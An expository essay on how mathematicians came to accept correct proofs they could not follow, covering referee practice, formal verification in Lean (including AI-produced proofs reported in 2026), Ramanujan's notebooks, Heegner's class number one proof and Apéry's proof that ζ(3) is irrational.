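# Valid results that experts could not read for years, and what settled them

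## What it means to settle a proof that experts cannot read

A mathematical proof is an argument that a statement must be true, given axioms and results that mathematicians already accept. A statement with a proof is a theorem, and a statement that people believe but cannot yet prove is a conjecture. When someone proves a conjecture, they usually write a paper, a specialist reads it for a journal, and other mathematicians start to use the result. But specialists could not get through some important proofs, in some cases for decades, and several of these proofs were correct all along. The problem became pressing in 2026, when AI systems began to produce proofs faster than people could read them. Here, following a proof means understanding each step and why it holds. The question is what evidence can justify accepting a result before anyone follows its proof.

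### Proofs as mathematicians write them

*Checking correctness in mathematical peer review* (Greiffenhagen, 2024), the most detailed study of how journals handle proofs, describes published proofs as arguments that one mathematician writes for others to understand. In an idealised proof, each step follows by logic from the ones before, but mathematicians leave steps out of published proofs on purpose, because a proof with every detail would be too long to take in. They write "it is easy to see that" and rely on the reader to see it. How easy a step is depends on who is talking. Ralph Boas joked that one colleague's "obvious" meant obvious, another's meant half an hour of work, and John von Neumann's meant three months if you were a genius.

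Much of the knowledge a reader must bring to a proof is not in print. In his 1994 essay *On proof and progress in mathematics*, the geometer Thurston recalled learning as a student that each field has theorems that everyone cites and few have checked, some of them with no written source. He also found published theorems that people in the field knew to be false. He wrote that one specialist can often explain a significant new proof to another in minutes. The same proof takes an hour in a lecture and 15 or 20 pages in a journal, and those pages make sense mainly to people who already share the background.

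A gap is a step for which the author gives no adequate argument, whether or not the step is true. In *Peer review and knowledge by testimony in mathematics*, Geist, Löwe and Van Kerkhove (2010) adopt the philosopher Don Fallis's distinction between gaps where the author checked the details but omitted them for brevity and gaps where the author never checked them. The two kinds can look the same on the page.

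An unchecked step can also be very small. Hiroki Fukui, a forensic psychiatrist, tried to solve a well-known open problem in a sixty-page manuscript, which argued that no three-by-three magic square (a grid whose rows, columns and diagonals all have the same sum) consists of nine different square numbers. Fukui (2026) recounts in *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* that one step needed certain formulas never to take a square number as their value. The manuscript argued only that the formulas were not squares of polynomials, which is a weaker claim. For example, t² + 1 is not the square of any polynomial, but at t = 0 it equals 1, which is a square number. Fukui saw the difference only after he began rewriting the argument for a computer to check and had to state the missing claim on its own line. The claim may be true, but the manuscript did not prove it.

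### What a referee checks

A referee is a specialist, usually anonymous to the author, whom a journal's editor asks to judge a submitted paper. Most of what is known about how referees work in mathematics comes from interviews, including 95 by Greiffenhagen, nearly all with journal editors. Editors usually ask for only one report on correctness, because checking a paper takes too much work to do twice. The interviewees said they averaged eight to ten hours per paper, though one remembered spending six weeks doing nothing else.

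Referees spend few of those hours reading line by line. They identify the main steps of the argument, decide which parts are routine, and concentrate on the place where the proof has to do something new, giving much less attention to passages that seem plausible. One interviewee described opening a 70-page paper at page 37, having thought about the problem before and knowing where the difficulty had to be. This is a sensible way to use limited time, but it depends on the referee knowing the subject well enough to predict where the difficulty lies. When a paper uses unfamiliar language or approaches the problem from an unexpected direction, the referee has no way of knowing which pages need the closest reading.

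Referees rarely find a mistake that invalidates a result. More often they report a step they cannot follow, and the author supplies the missing detail. Occasionally neither side can convince the other. One of Greiffenhagen's interviewees had spent several weeks with a colleague on a paper they both thought was wrong, without finding an error. Another editor could get no replies about a submission, and learned at a party that this was because the specialists doubted the result but had not yet found a mistake.

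All the interviewees placed the main responsibility for correctness on the author. The American Mathematical Society asks only that the referee be "reasonably convinced". When Geist and colleagues surveyed 13 editors, about half expected a referee to check every detail. A referee's approval is therefore some evidence that a proof is correct, and editors do not treat it as more than that. Serious mistakes tend to come out later, when someone tries to use the result or prove it another way.

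### Formal proofs

A formal proof leaves no steps for the reader to fill in. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Hales (2026) defines it as a proof checked exhaustively down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Thomas Hales proved a famous conjecture about the densest packing of spheres and then led the effort to have a computer check the proof. People could in principle do this checking by hand, but there are far too many steps, so they use a proof assistant, which is software such as Lean in which a person or an AI system writes the proof and a program checks it.

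The two papers that completed the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem filled one issue of a journal in 1995. The formal proof that Anthropic announced in September 2026 is 13 million lines long, in part because it must also include machine-checkable proofs of the results that the two papers cite.

In 1994, Thurston called formal proofs "out of reach and mostly irrelevant". They are no longer out of reach. Whether they are irrelevant depends on what one wants from a proof, and Thurston wanted people to understand it. A formal proof can be correct in every line and useless for that purpose. It also certifies only the theorem as stated in code. As Fukui stresses, people have to judge whether that is the theorem mathematicians have in mind.

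### Three senses of "settled"

When mathematicians call a matter settled, they may mean that the statement is known to be true, that the proposed proof is known to be correct, or that people understand why the result holds. Much confusion about unreadable proofs comes from switching between these meanings.

An invented example shows how they differ. Suppose somebody claims that the first n odd numbers add up to n², and offers this proof. The formula works for n = 1, 2 and 3, since 1 = 1, 1 + 3 = 4 and 1 + 3 + 5 = 9. Both sides are quadratic polynomials in n. Two quadratic polynomials that agree at three values agree everywhere, so the formula always holds.

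A careful reader objects that the sum of the first n odd numbers gets longer as n grows, and the author has given no reason to think that it is a quadratic polynomial. The reader can add up the first thousand odd numbers and get exactly 1,000,000, which is a good reason to believe that the sum is always n² but doesn't fill the gap in the proof. Then a colleague proves the same statement another way. The formula holds for n = 1. Going from n to n + 1 adds the odd number 2n + 1, and n² + 2n + 1 = (n + 1)², so if the formula holds for one number, it holds for the next. This settles that the statement is true, but the original proof still has the gap.

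Later someone shows that adding up the values of a linear expression always gives a quadratic expression. This fills the gap, and the original proof turns out to be correct too. Still, a reader could check every line of it without understanding why odd numbers should add up to squares. Drawing dots helps explain this. Adding a border of five dots along two adjacent sides of a two-by-two square makes a three-by-three square, the next border takes seven dots, and so on.

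In research mathematics, too, a true statement can have a wrong proof. One of the editors whom Greiffenhagen interviewed withdrew his own paper after he found a serious mistake at the proof-reading stage that the referee had missed. Two years later somebody else proved the result.

Experts can also understand a proof's ideas before the proof is correct. Andrew Wiles announced his proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 1993. Thurston observed at the time that experts soon believed it was basically right because of its high-level ideas, long before anyone could check the details. A referee's questions then exposed a gap that took a year to repair. The experts had judged the strategy well, but the 1993 proof was incomplete.

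The reverse case is newer. In August 2026 the mathematician Terence Tao warned in *Mathematics in the Age of AI* (2026), an essay based on a public lecture, that a computer might soon confirm the proof of an important theorem while nobody alive could explain how the proof works. This happened on 21 November, when the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified a proof of that hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, one day after the proof was released. The number theorist Kevin Buzzard commented, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true" (quoted in McBurnett (2026), *After the heroes*).

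Understanding also comes in degrees, while the other two senses mostly do not. Tao distinguishes the stage when someone can explain a proof clearly from the stage when other mathematicians have absorbed it into their own work. In the last stage, the result slowly reaches the textbooks with "its right proof rather than its first proof".

### Why experts could not read them

The obstacles differ from case to case, and more than one can apply to the same work. The cases in the coming sections fall roughly under these heads:

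- There were no proofs to read. Srinivasa Ramanujan filled notebooks with formulas and mostly left out how he had reached them.
- The proof was in a new language. Alexander Grothendieck, from the late 1950s, and Shinichi Mochizuki, in 2012, each worked inside a framework, a body of new definitions and general theorems that a reader has to learn first.
- The author's style or reputation put readers off. Kurt Heegner worked outside the universities, and Louis de Branges had announced proofs before that turned out to be wrong.
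- The proof was too long. The classification of the finite simple groups, the basic building blocks of finite symmetry, is spread over hundreds of articles by about a hundred authors, and Fukui notes that no referee ever read the whole.
- The proof contained a long computation. The proof of 1976 that four colours are enough for any map depends on a check of many cases that nobody could do by hand.
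- A machine wrote the proof as code. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis came out as 17 million lines of Lean, and Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, reports that attempts to write it out in prose ran past 250,000 pages.

The obstacle to reading a result determines what evidence is available in the meantime. Anyone can test a formula numerically without knowing where it came from. Many readers can divide up a long proof, and a second team can repeat a computation with its own program. But if a proof is written in a new language, somebody has to learn the language before the checking can start. Thurston's readers faced this when he developed a new approach to three-dimensional spaces. He mailed his notes to about 1,200 people, and the typical reply was that the notes were inspiring and that a seminar had just spent three weeks working out the details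 of one section. He wrote that the background was in his head and not in the mathematical community.

An author's reputation can also be an obstacle, because it affects whether anyone tries to read the proof. Referees read known authors less strictly and unknown ones with more suspicion, and editors pass on warnings about people whose papers have been wrong before. Checking takes so long that it is hard to see how they could do otherwise. But this makes silence about an outsider's paper weak evidence against it, since specialists may have found a problem or may never have looked.

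Fukui received an unusually candid judgement of this kind. The reviewer who rejected his magic-square paper had not searched for an error. The reviewer explained that claimed proofs of this problem almost always contain one, that few number theorists would agree to look for it, and that this paper was unlikely to be the exception. Fukui calls this a forecast rather than a finding. The forecast was correct, and it rested on a base rate, the share of claims of a given kind that turn out to be right. The other cases in this subject need a base rate too, but one is seldom available.

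### The cases that people remember

The list above is a poor guide to that base rate. Apart from Mochizuki's, which is still in dispute, every case on it ended with the main result standing. People remember Heegner because he was right, but historians rarely write about the many manuscripts that nobody could follow and that were wrong. Tao mentions that any mathematician with a public email address receives a steady stream of supposed proofs of the Riemann hypothesis. He sees the same bias in what the public hears about AI and mathematics, where only successes get announced. Anyone who studied only the vindicated cases would conclude that experts should be far more patient with unreadable work than the full record supports.

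On November 20, 2026, the day the code for the Riemann hypothesis appeared, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis that Alessandro Masullo had written without a machine. Torres reports that readers using AI models pointed out problems in the draft within hours. If those problems are real, the draft fails to prove its conclusion, even though the conclusion is true. No specialist could have read either proof in full that day, so unreadability did not indicate which one was sound.

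## Ramanujan's notebooks: numerical tests, then proofs supplied by others

Srinivasa Ramanujan (1887–1920) left more than 3,000 formulas in his notebooks and almost no proofs. Without proofs to check, readers could calculate both sides of a formula and compare them, or judge it by his record on formulas that somebody had already proved. Both kinds of evidence were reliable for most of his work but misleading for his claims about prime numbers.

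Ramanujan grew up poor in southern India and failed his college examinations because he would study nothing but mathematics. He learned much of the subject from Carr's *Synopsis*, a list of about 6,000 theorems with very brief proofs. In *Ramanujan's Notebooks Part 1*, Berndt (1985) explains that the notebooks lack proofs partly because Ramanujan modelled them on Carr's book, worked on a slate since paper was expensive, and kept the notebooks for his own use. Many of his arguments would not have satisfied a referee, because he often rearranged infinite series and took limits without justification.

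### The letter of January 1913

On 16 January 1913 Ramanujan, then a clerk at the Madras Port Trust, wrote to the Cambridge mathematician G. H. Hardy. In that letter and another in February, Ramanujan stated about 120 theorems. Berndt repeats a second-hand report that two other English mathematicians had returned earlier letters from Ramanujan without comment.

In a 1936 lecture, "The Indian mathematician Ramanujan", published in 1937 and reprinted in his book *Ramanujan* (1940), Hardy described his reaction to fifteen formulas he had picked as a fair sample of Ramanujan's work. He recognised some of them, including one of Laplace's and another that had appeared in a 1907 paper by L. J. Rogers. Two were integrals that Hardy, an expert on integrals, thought he could prove, and he did, with more trouble than he had expected. Some series were harder than they looked and made him suspect that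 Ramanujan was holding back more general theorems. Hardy said that three formulas about continued fractions "defeated me completely".

One of those three concerns a fraction that never ends:

1/(1 + e^(−2π)/(1 + e^(−4π)/(1 + e^(−6π)/(1 + …)))) = (√((5 + √5)/2) − (1 + √5)/2) × e^(2π/5)

A pocket calculator is enough to test this identity, because the powers of e on the left shrink so fast that you need only two levels of the fraction. Both sides come to 0.99813604.

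Hardy instead wrote that the three formulas must be true because, if they were not, "no one would have had the imagination to invent them". He had also considered fraud, but decided that great mathematicians are more common than "humbugs of such incredible skill". According to Berndt, Hardy and his colleague J. E. Littlewood studied the letter for about two and a half hours before concluding that its author was a genius.

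Ramanujan's formulas were good evidence that he was brilliant and honest, but weaker evidence that any single formula was correct, because a brilliant and honest mathematician can still be wrong. Other mathematicians later proved thirteen of Hardy's fifteen examples, including the three Hardy could not prove. One of the remaining two was false, and Hardy called the other misleading.

Hardy estimated that about two-thirds of Ramanujan's best work in India was rediscovery, though Berndt thinks this is too high for the notebooks. The rediscovered formulas added little to Ramanujan's claim to originality, but others had already proved them, so Hardy could use them to check how accurate Ramanujan was. This check only works if Ramanujan had not copied the formulas from books, which is partly why his honesty mattered to the argument.

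Hardy wrote back asking for proofs. His obituary of Ramanujan, *Srinivasa Ramanujan* (1921), prints part of the reply. Ramanujan said that under his theory 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + … equals −1/12, and that Hardy would direct him to the lunatic asylum if he explained. He proposed a test instead: "Verify the results I give". If they agreed with Hardy's own, Hardy should grant that there might be some truth in his theory.

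### Counting the partitions of 200

The false formula among Hardy's fifteen was one of the most useful, because it led to Hardy and Ramanujan's joint work on partitions. A partition of a whole number is a way of writing it as a sum of positive whole numbers, ignoring order. The number 4 has five partitions: 4, 3 + 1, 2 + 2, 2 + 1 + 1 and 1 + 1 + 1 + 1. The count grows quickly. Major Percy MacMahon calculated by hand that 200 has 3,972,999,029,388 partitions.

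Hardy and Ramanujan had found that the number of partitions of n is roughly e^(π√(2n/3))/(4n√3). For n = 200 this gives about 4.10 trillion, which is 3% too high. They also had a more precise formula, a sum of several terms, whose first term falls about 36,200 short of the true count. Adding the second term makes the total 81 too high, and the third makes it 7 too low. After eight terms the total was within 0.004 of MacMahon's count. Hardy wrote that they had "never dared to hope for such a result".

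The calculation was more accurate than Hardy and Ramanujan's proof guaranteed. They had so far proved that their formula gives a good approximation, but not one close enough to identify the exact whole number. MacMahon's figure prompted them to look for a stronger theorem, and they proved that if n is large enough and the number of terms grows in proportion to √n, rounding the total gives the exact count.

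They had not shown how large n had to be. D. H. Lehmer later added 21 terms of the formula for n = 721 and got 161061755750279477635534762.0041. A wrong total would land that close to a whole number by chance less than once in a hundred tries. Hardy still called this only "a very strong presumption". Hans Rademacher then changed the formula slightly so that its infinite sum equals the number of partitions exactly, and proved an explicit limit on the error after any number of terms.

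### Seventeen million digits from an unproved formula

In 1914 Ramanujan published 17 series for 1/π without proofs. Thang and Wangsa (2024), in *A Proof of Ramanujan's Classic π Formula*, write out the most celebrated of them:

1/π = (2√2/9801) × the sum, over n = 0, 1, 2, …, of (4n)! × (1103 + 26390n) / ((n!)⁴ × 396⁴ⁿ)

The n = 0 term in the sum is 1103. Stopping there gives π ≈ 9801/(2206√2) = 3.14159273, which is right to six decimal places. The next term adds only 0.0000268 to the 1103, but it makes π right to fifteen places. Each further term adds about eight digits, according to *History of the formulas and algorithms for pi* (2008).

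In November 1985 Bill Gosper used this series to calculate 17,526,100 digits of π, then a world record, according to *Ramanujan in Computing Technology* (2021). Nobody had yet proved the formula. Jonathan and Peter Borwein published proofs of all 17 series in 1987. Thang and Wangsa point out that the Borweins left out the calculation of one constant this series depends on, and give their own proof.

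Ramanujan's own notebooks show why agreement to fifteen places is not conclusive. *And Free Lunch for All*, Kupershmidt's review of Berndt's edition, lists several of Ramanujan's approximations to π. One of them, (12/√190) × log((3 + √10)(√8 + √10)), is right to 18 decimal places but is not equal to π. After two terms of the 1914 series, a sceptic could still have suspected that its sum was also only close to π. In that case the agreement would have stopped at some digit, but the series went on gaining about eight correct digits with every term. Gosper's digits tested the series where they overlapped with digits calculated from proved formulas, but his digits beyond the old record depended on the series being correct.

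### The false claims about prime numbers

Ramanujan's first letter also offered a formula for the number of primes below any given number, "the error being negligible". He said it could count the primes up to 100 million with generally no error, and sometimes an error of 1 or 2. There are 5,761,455 primes below 100 million, and his formula is off by 97, which is still a very good approximation. At 3 million the error happens to round to zero. But the error does not stay small for ever, although he believed it did. The checks he quoted were for 50, 300 and 1,000, where the formula was wrong by no more than 0.2.

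Hardy later went through Ramanujan's argument and found steps that were false, as well as steps that merely lacked a justification. One concerned the sum

log 2 × (2e^(−2y) + 4e^(−4y) + 8e^(−8y) + …)

Ramanujan claimed that y times this sum tends to 1 as y approaches zero. In fact it oscillates around 1 by about one part in 100,000, which is too little to notice when calculating to four decimal places. When Hardy objected, Ramanujan produced a corrected formula that included the oscillation.

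Hardy thought Ramanujan's theory of primes failed because Ramanujan had never learned the theory of functions of a complex variable. The irregularities in the primes depend on the complex numbers at which the Riemann zeta function equals zero, which are the subject of the Riemann hypothesis. Ramanujan's theory was roughly what would be true if there were no such numbers.

Tables of primes had also misled much better-informed mathematicians. Carl Friedrich Gauss estimated the number of primes below x with the logarithmic integral, li(x), which is the integral of 1/log t up to x. For primes below 10 million the estimate is 339 too high, and it was too high at every point anyone had checked. Gauss and others thought it very probable that it was always too high. In 1914 Littlewood proved that it switches between too high and too low infinitely often.

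Littlewood's proof did not show where the number of primes up to x first exceeds the estimate li(x). In 1933 Stanley Skewes showed, assuming the Riemann hypothesis, that this happens before 10^(10^(10^34)). Hardy compared this bound with the number of possible games of chess if the board were the universe and the pieces were its protons. He doubted that anyone would ever know a specific x for which the number of primes exceeds the estimate.

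No table could have revealed the switch, because the effect that causes it outgrows the opposing effect too slowly. On average, Gauss's estimate is too high by about √x/log x. The primes also fluctuate around that average, and Littlewood showed that the fluctuations sometimes exceed it by a factor that grows, apart from a constant, like log log log x. Log log log x grows without limit, but it is only 1.1 when x is a billion and 1.7 when x is 10^100. One would therefore expect the tables to show no exception whether or not the pattern eventually failed.

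A numerical test is much better evidence for some claims than for others. If the claim is that two particular numbers are equal, each further digit computed is another chance for it to fail. If the claim is about every large x, a table covers only the smaller values. Even a claim with a neat formula on each side can pass a short test and fail soon after. Kupershmidt gives an example that Ramanujan wrote down and then crossed out. One side counts the ways to write n as a sum of primes, so that 7 gives three: 7, 5 + 2 and 3 + 2 + 2. The other side gives the same count for every n from 2 to 20, but at n = 21 the counts are 30 and 31.

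Numerical tests can help a specialist decide whether a proof is worth reading, as they did with Louis de Branges's proof in 1984. Hardy wanted a proof, not just numerical evidence, for Ramanujan's claims about primes.

### Proving the notebooks entry by entry

In the decade after Ramanujan's death, English mathematicians proved most of the formulas in his letters. The notebooks were a much larger job. G. N. Watson and B. M. Wilson agreed in 1929 to edit them and expected it to take five years. Watson told the London Mathematical Society in 1931 that one pair of formulas had taken him a month. Wilson died in 1935, aged 38, and Watson gave up in the late 1930s. In 1957 the Tata Institute in Bombay published photographs of the pages without commentary.

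Berndt came across the notebooks in 1974. He told Rao, in the 2001 interview *Prof. Bruce C. Berndt*, that he had read two papers proving some of Ramanujan's formulas, realised that a theorem of his own would prove them too, and gone to the library to look for more. Of the few thousand he found there, he could prove only a few. In 1977 he started on a chapter of 87 results, which took him about a year. Then he learned that Watson's and Wilson's notes had survived. He said he could not have finished without Watson's work on four of the hardest chapters.

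Berndt's edition appeared in five volumes between 1985 and 1998 and covers 3,254 results by his own count. He called the count unofficial because it depends on how one counts examples and corollaries. In the first volume, he wrote that the notebooks contain scattered minor errors and misprints but "very few serious errors". According to Kupershmidt, a handful of claims are seriously wrong and have not been repaired.

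That low figure depends partly on generous reading. Several entries look false as written but become true once the editor works out what Ramanujan meant. For example, he uses the same symbol sometimes for the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/x, sometimes for a smooth function that agrees with it at whole numbers, and sometimes for an approximation to both. Generous reading seems fair, since Ramanujan was writing for himself, but it means "very few serious errors" describes the formulas after an expert had interpreted them.

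The notebooks also contain true statements with bad proofs. One entry gives a formula for the approximate size of a class of infinite series. Berndt calls it beautiful and deep, but found that Ramanujan's brief argument for it fails for every example Ramanujan gave. He thought it lucky that nobody had told Ramanujan to leave the entry out.

Disproofs also needed checking. In 1928 Geraldine Stanley published a paper arguing that two of Ramanujan's assertions were false. *On some claims in Ramanujan's 'unpublished' manuscript* reports that both of her arguments contained invalidating errors, which later authors corrected.

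Work on the entries continues. *Learning from Ramanujan* (2026) looks for simpler explanations of formulas that so far have only elaborate proofs. *An elementary treatment of Ramanujan's elementary continued fractions* (2026) corrects the statements of two entries, using an earlier version in Ramanujan's notebooks.

### The lost notebook and the mock theta functions

Ramanujan returned to India in 1919 and worked until his death the next year. His papers from that period eventually reached Watson. After Watson died in 1965, a colleague, J. M. Whittaker, visited his widow and found a room covered about a foot deep in papers that were due to be burned within days. Andrews (2018, slides), in *Ramanujan's Lost Notebook in Five Volumes*, quotes Whittaker's recollection that he pulled out the Ramanujan pages by luck. The pages went to Trinity College, Cambridge, where George Andrews found them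 in 1976. Andrews told Schneider (2012), in *Uncovering Ramanujan's "Lost" Notebook*, that he was visiting Cambridge partly because air fares were much cheaper for trips of three weeks or more.

The manuscript has 138 pages and more than 600 formulas, again without proofs. Andrews and Berndt edited it in five volumes, finishing in 2018. Many of the formulas concern what Ramanujan called "mock" theta functions, which he had described in his last letter to Hardy, in January 1920. One example is

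f(q) = 1 + q/(1 + q)² + q⁴/((1 + q)²(1 + q²)²) + …

This expands to 1 + q − 2q² + 3q³ − …, and Ramanujan gave a formula for the approximate size of the coefficients. For q⁹⁹ his formula gives 17,466, which is 0.2% below the true value of 17,503.

In the 1930s, Watson proved several of the claims about mock theta functions in Ramanujan's 1920 letter to Hardy. But Ramanujan had given only examples and a loose description, and nobody knew what these functions had in common until Sander Zwegers explained it in his 2002 doctoral thesis.

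Ordinary theta functions have a symmetry. For example, replacing t by 1/t in the sum 1 + 2e^(−πt) + 2e^(−4πt) + 2e^(−9πt) + … multiplies the sum by √t. Mock theta functions behave much like theta functions near the points where they become infinite, but a similar replacement leaves an extra term. For each of Ramanujan's examples, Zwegers showed how to build a correction that cancels this term. The corrected function has the full symmetry, but the correction is a less well-behaved kind of function and can't be written as a power series in q.

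Mathematicians now place the corrected functions in a larger family, the harmonic Maass forms, which provides a general definition and a new way to prove identities. If the correction terms in a proposed identity cancel, what remains has the ordinary symmetry. Two functions of the same type with that symmetry are equal if enough of their opening coefficients agree. Checking finitely many coefficients is therefore a complete proof, just as checking three values is enough to prove that two quadratic polynomials are equal. Dean Hickerson had already proved the mock theta conjectures, a group of identities from the lost notebook, in the 1980s without this theory.

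### What the low error rate justified

Nobody could know the error rate of the notebooks until Berndt had worked through them. In 1930, mathematicians could judge from Ramanujan's letters, which contained about 120 formulas he had chosen to show off. Most of these had been proved by then, so it was reasonable to think that an unproved series or continued fraction in the notebooks was probably true. That was enough for Watson to spend a month proving a pair of formulas. Much later, Gosper, who also had calculations to support it, relied on one unproved formula for a record computation.

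The mistakes in Ramanujan's letters were concentrated in his claims about primes, and Hardy could say which piece of knowledge Ramanujan was missing. A good average over all his work would have hidden this weakness, so his success in other subjects was not a reason to believe another claim about primes.

Other mathematicians also could not have safely relied on the unproved formulas in their own proofs. Suppose that ten of the 3,254 results are seriously wrong. A result picked at random would then have a 99.7% chance of being right, but if a new proof used a hundred results picked at random, the chance that all of them were right would be only about 74%.

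There was also some doubt about exactly what the formulas claimed, because Ramanujan rarely stated the conditions under which they hold. Berndt found that in many cases the only way to find these conditions was to construct a proof.

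## Small groups who read step by step: Heegner, Apéry, de Branges and Perelman

Unlike Ramanujan, who left formulas without proofs, Kurt Heegner, Roger Apéry, Louis de Branges and Grigori Perelman offered proofs, but specialists could not follow them at first. A few people worked through each proof, supplied what was missing and found it essentially correct. This took two months for Apéry, a few months for de Branges and about three and a half years for Perelman. Heegner's proof went unconfirmed for about 15 years, and for most of that time nobody was seriously trying to read it.

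### Heegner and the nine fields

A whole number breaks into primes in only one way, but this can fail in larger number systems. If you allow numbers of the form a + b√−5, for example, then 6 equals both 2 × 3 and (1 + √−5)(1 − √−5), and none of these four factors breaks down further. Each system has a class number, which is 1 when factorisation is unique and larger otherwise. The class number one problem is to list all the imaginary quadratic fields (systems built from the square root of a negative number) in which factorisation is unique.

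Carl Friedrich Gauss's tables of 1801 led to the conjecture that exactly nine imaginary quadratic fields have class number one. Mathematicians label them by discriminant: −3, −4, −7, −8, −11, −19, −43, −67 and −163. Goldfeld (1985), in *Gauss' Class Number Problem for Imaginary Quadratic Fields*, links the field with discriminant −163 to Leonhard Euler's 1772 observation that x² − x + 41 is prime for every x from 1 to 40. In 1934 Hans Heilbronn and Edward Linfoot proved that at most one field was missing from the list. A tenth field would have contradicted a generalised form of the Riemann hypothesis, so mathematicians had good reason to think the list was complete, but they could not prove it.

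Heegner published a proof in 1952, when he was 58. In a second review of Heegner's *Diophantine analysis and modular forms*, Patterson (2011) writes that Heegner had worked in electronics, turned to mathematics around 1933, and lived in considerable poverty after the war. Goldfeld describes him as a high school teacher who went around telling people that he had solved Gauss's problem.

The proof uses the modular function j, which assigns a number to each field. When factorisation is unique, that number is an ordinary whole number. For −163 it is −640320³. Short arguments deal with −4, −7 and −8. For any other field with unique factorisation, Heegner argued that functions related to j produce whole numbers x and y with

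y² = 2x(x³ + 1)

He then found all six whole-number solutions of this equation. Each solution leads back to its field through z = 2(x² + y), because −4z(z³ + 4) is the cube root of j.

| Solution (x, y) | z | Cube root of j | Discriminant |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | −3 |
| (1, −2) | −2 | −32 | −11 |
| (−1, 0) | 2 | −96 | −19 |
| (2, −6) | −4 | −960 | −43 |
| (1, 2) | 6 | −5280 | −67 |
| (2, 6) | 20 | −640320 | −163 |

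A tenth field would need a seventh solution, so there is no tenth field.

The difficult step is the claim that x and y are whole numbers. Heegner simply stated it, as if it followed from general theory. That theory was in Heinrich Weber's *Algebra*, a textbook from around 1900. Birch (2004) writes in *Heegner Points* that the subject had gone so far out of fashion that by 1952 nobody knew Weber's book well enough to appreciate what Heegner had done. Heegner also wrote tersely, in German full of obsolete terms. Bruno Schoeneberg, who reviewed the paper in 1954, said he found the proofs incomprehensible in several places. Patterson thinks that neither Schoeneberg nor the American reviewer made much effort to follow the argument.

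The few readers who knew the theory had some reason to be wary. Weber and his successors had made mistakes, and Patterson notes that earlier applications of their work either used little of it or gave results that people could confirm in other ways. Heegner's was the first solution to an open problem that depended on the full theory.

Doubters eventually objected that Heegner's proof depended on an unproved conjecture by Weber. The conjecture was that one of Weber's functions takes values in a smaller field than expected. Harold Stark, in *The Gauss Class-Number Problems* (2007), calls this objection "absolutely false". Heegner used the conjecture elsewhere in the paper, but not in his proof about the nine fields. Stark had come across the paper in 1963 while working on a doctoral thesis about the same problem. That year, participants at a conference in Boulder, Colorado, reaffirmed that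 Heegner was wrong. Stark calls this fortunate "for me, if not for mathematics", because the problem still counted as open and he could graduate.

### What the second proofs showed

Alan Baker published a proof in 1966, and Stark published another in 1967. Baker built on the work of Alexander Gelfond and Yuri Linnik, who had shown that a theorem about combinations of three logarithms would solve the problem. He proved a theorem of that kind, which left only a finite calculation. Stark arrived at the same equations as Heegner. Goldfeld calls Stark's proof very similar to Heegner's, while Stark invites anyone who thinks they are the same to read both papers.

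Each of these proofs showed that the list of nine was complete. Baker's revealed very little about whether Heegner's argument was sound, because everyone already expected the answer to be nine, and a faulty proof would have ended with nine too. Stark's revealed more, because he had reached Heegner's equations by a route that people trusted, so the step that earlier readers had doubted was probably right. In general, a second proof strongly supports the first only if the conclusion was surprising or the two proofs share comparable intermediate results.

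Heegner died in early 1965. Between 1966 and 1969, Max Deuring, Stark and Bryan Birch read his own proof and showed that a fairly short argument about fields justifies the doubtful step without any analysis of Heegner's functions. Birch recalls that colleagues had told him the paper was wrong. He had to read Weber first, though his German was not good, and by the end of 1967 he had decided that Heegner was right. He did not feel that he understood the work properly until perhaps 1973.

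These readers still disagree about whether to call the missing argument a gap. Goldfeld says that Deuring filled a gap, while Stark put the word in quotation marks in the title of his 1969 paper. Heegner gave no argument for the step, so the gap was real, but a reader who had mastered Weber's work could have filled it in 1952.

The delay also led mathematicians to overlook a part of the paper that nobody disputed. A congruent number is the area of a right-angled triangle whose sides are all whole numbers or fractions. For example, 5 is the area of the triangle with sides 3/2, 20/3 and 41/6. Heegner proved that every prime that leaves a remainder of 5 or 7 when divided by 8 is a congruent number. Birch says the proof was clearly correct, but nobody noticed its new method. He and others developed that method into the theory of Heegner points. In 1983 Benedict Gross and Don Zagier proved a theorem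 about these points. Combined with earlier work by Goldfeld, it solved Gauss's problem for every class number, apart from a finite amount of calculation.

### Apéry's recurrence

ζ(3) is the sum 1 + 1/8 + 1/27 + 1/64 + …, about 1.2020569. Euler showed that the corresponding sum with squares is π²/6, but he found no such formula for cubes, and for two centuries nobody knew whether ζ(3) was rational. In June 1978 Roger Apéry, a 61-year-old mathematician from Caen, claimed in a lecture near Marseille to prove that ζ(3) is irrational.

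Rumours of the proof had already met with scepticism, and the lecture turned this into "rank disbelief", according to *A Proof that Euler Missed* (van der Poorten, 2004; first published in 1979). Many in the audience heard only a string of unlikely assertions. Frits Beukers, who attended as a doctoral student, describes his reaction as "utter confusion" in *Consequences of Apéry's work on ζ(3)* (Beukers, 2003).

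The strangest assertion concerned a recurrence, a rule for calculating each term of a sequence from the two before it:

(n + 1)³ u(n + 1) = (34n³ + 51n² + 27n + 5) u(n) − n³ u(n − 1)

Start with u(0) = 1 and u(1) = 5. With n = 1 the rule gives 8u(2) = 117 × 5 − 1 = 584, so u(2) = 73. The next terms are 1445 and 33001. Every step involves dividing by a cube, so one would expect fractions to appear, but every term is a whole number. If you start with 0 and 6 instead, the next terms are 351/4 and 62531/36. Now divide each term of the second sequence by the matching term of the first:

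- 6/5 = 1.2
- 351/292 = 1.2020548
- 62531/52020 = 1.2020569012

The true value of ζ(3) is 1.2020569032, so the third fraction is already right to eight decimal places.

Apéry argued that these approximations are too good for ζ(3) to be rational. If a(n) is the whole-number sequence and c(n) is the other, the difference between c(n) and a(n) × ζ(3) is never zero, but it shrinks by a factor of about 34 at each step. Although c(n) is usually a fraction, multiplying it by the cube of the least common multiple of 1, 2, …, n gives a whole number. That cube grows by a factor of about 20 per step on average.

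Suppose ζ(3) were a fraction with denominator q. Then q times the multiplier times the difference would be a nonzero whole number, so its size would be at least 1. But each step multiplies the size of this product by roughly 20/34, so it eventually falls below 1. This contradiction shows that ζ(3) is irrational.

Anyone with a calculator could check the first few terms, but Apéry had not explained why the recurrence should produce whole numbers or approach ζ(3). Henri Cohen, Hendrik Lenstra and Alfred van der Poorten, with help from Zagier, took two months to write out a complete proof, according to *A Formal Proof of the Irrationality of ζ(3)* (Mahboubi and Sibut-Pinote, 2019).

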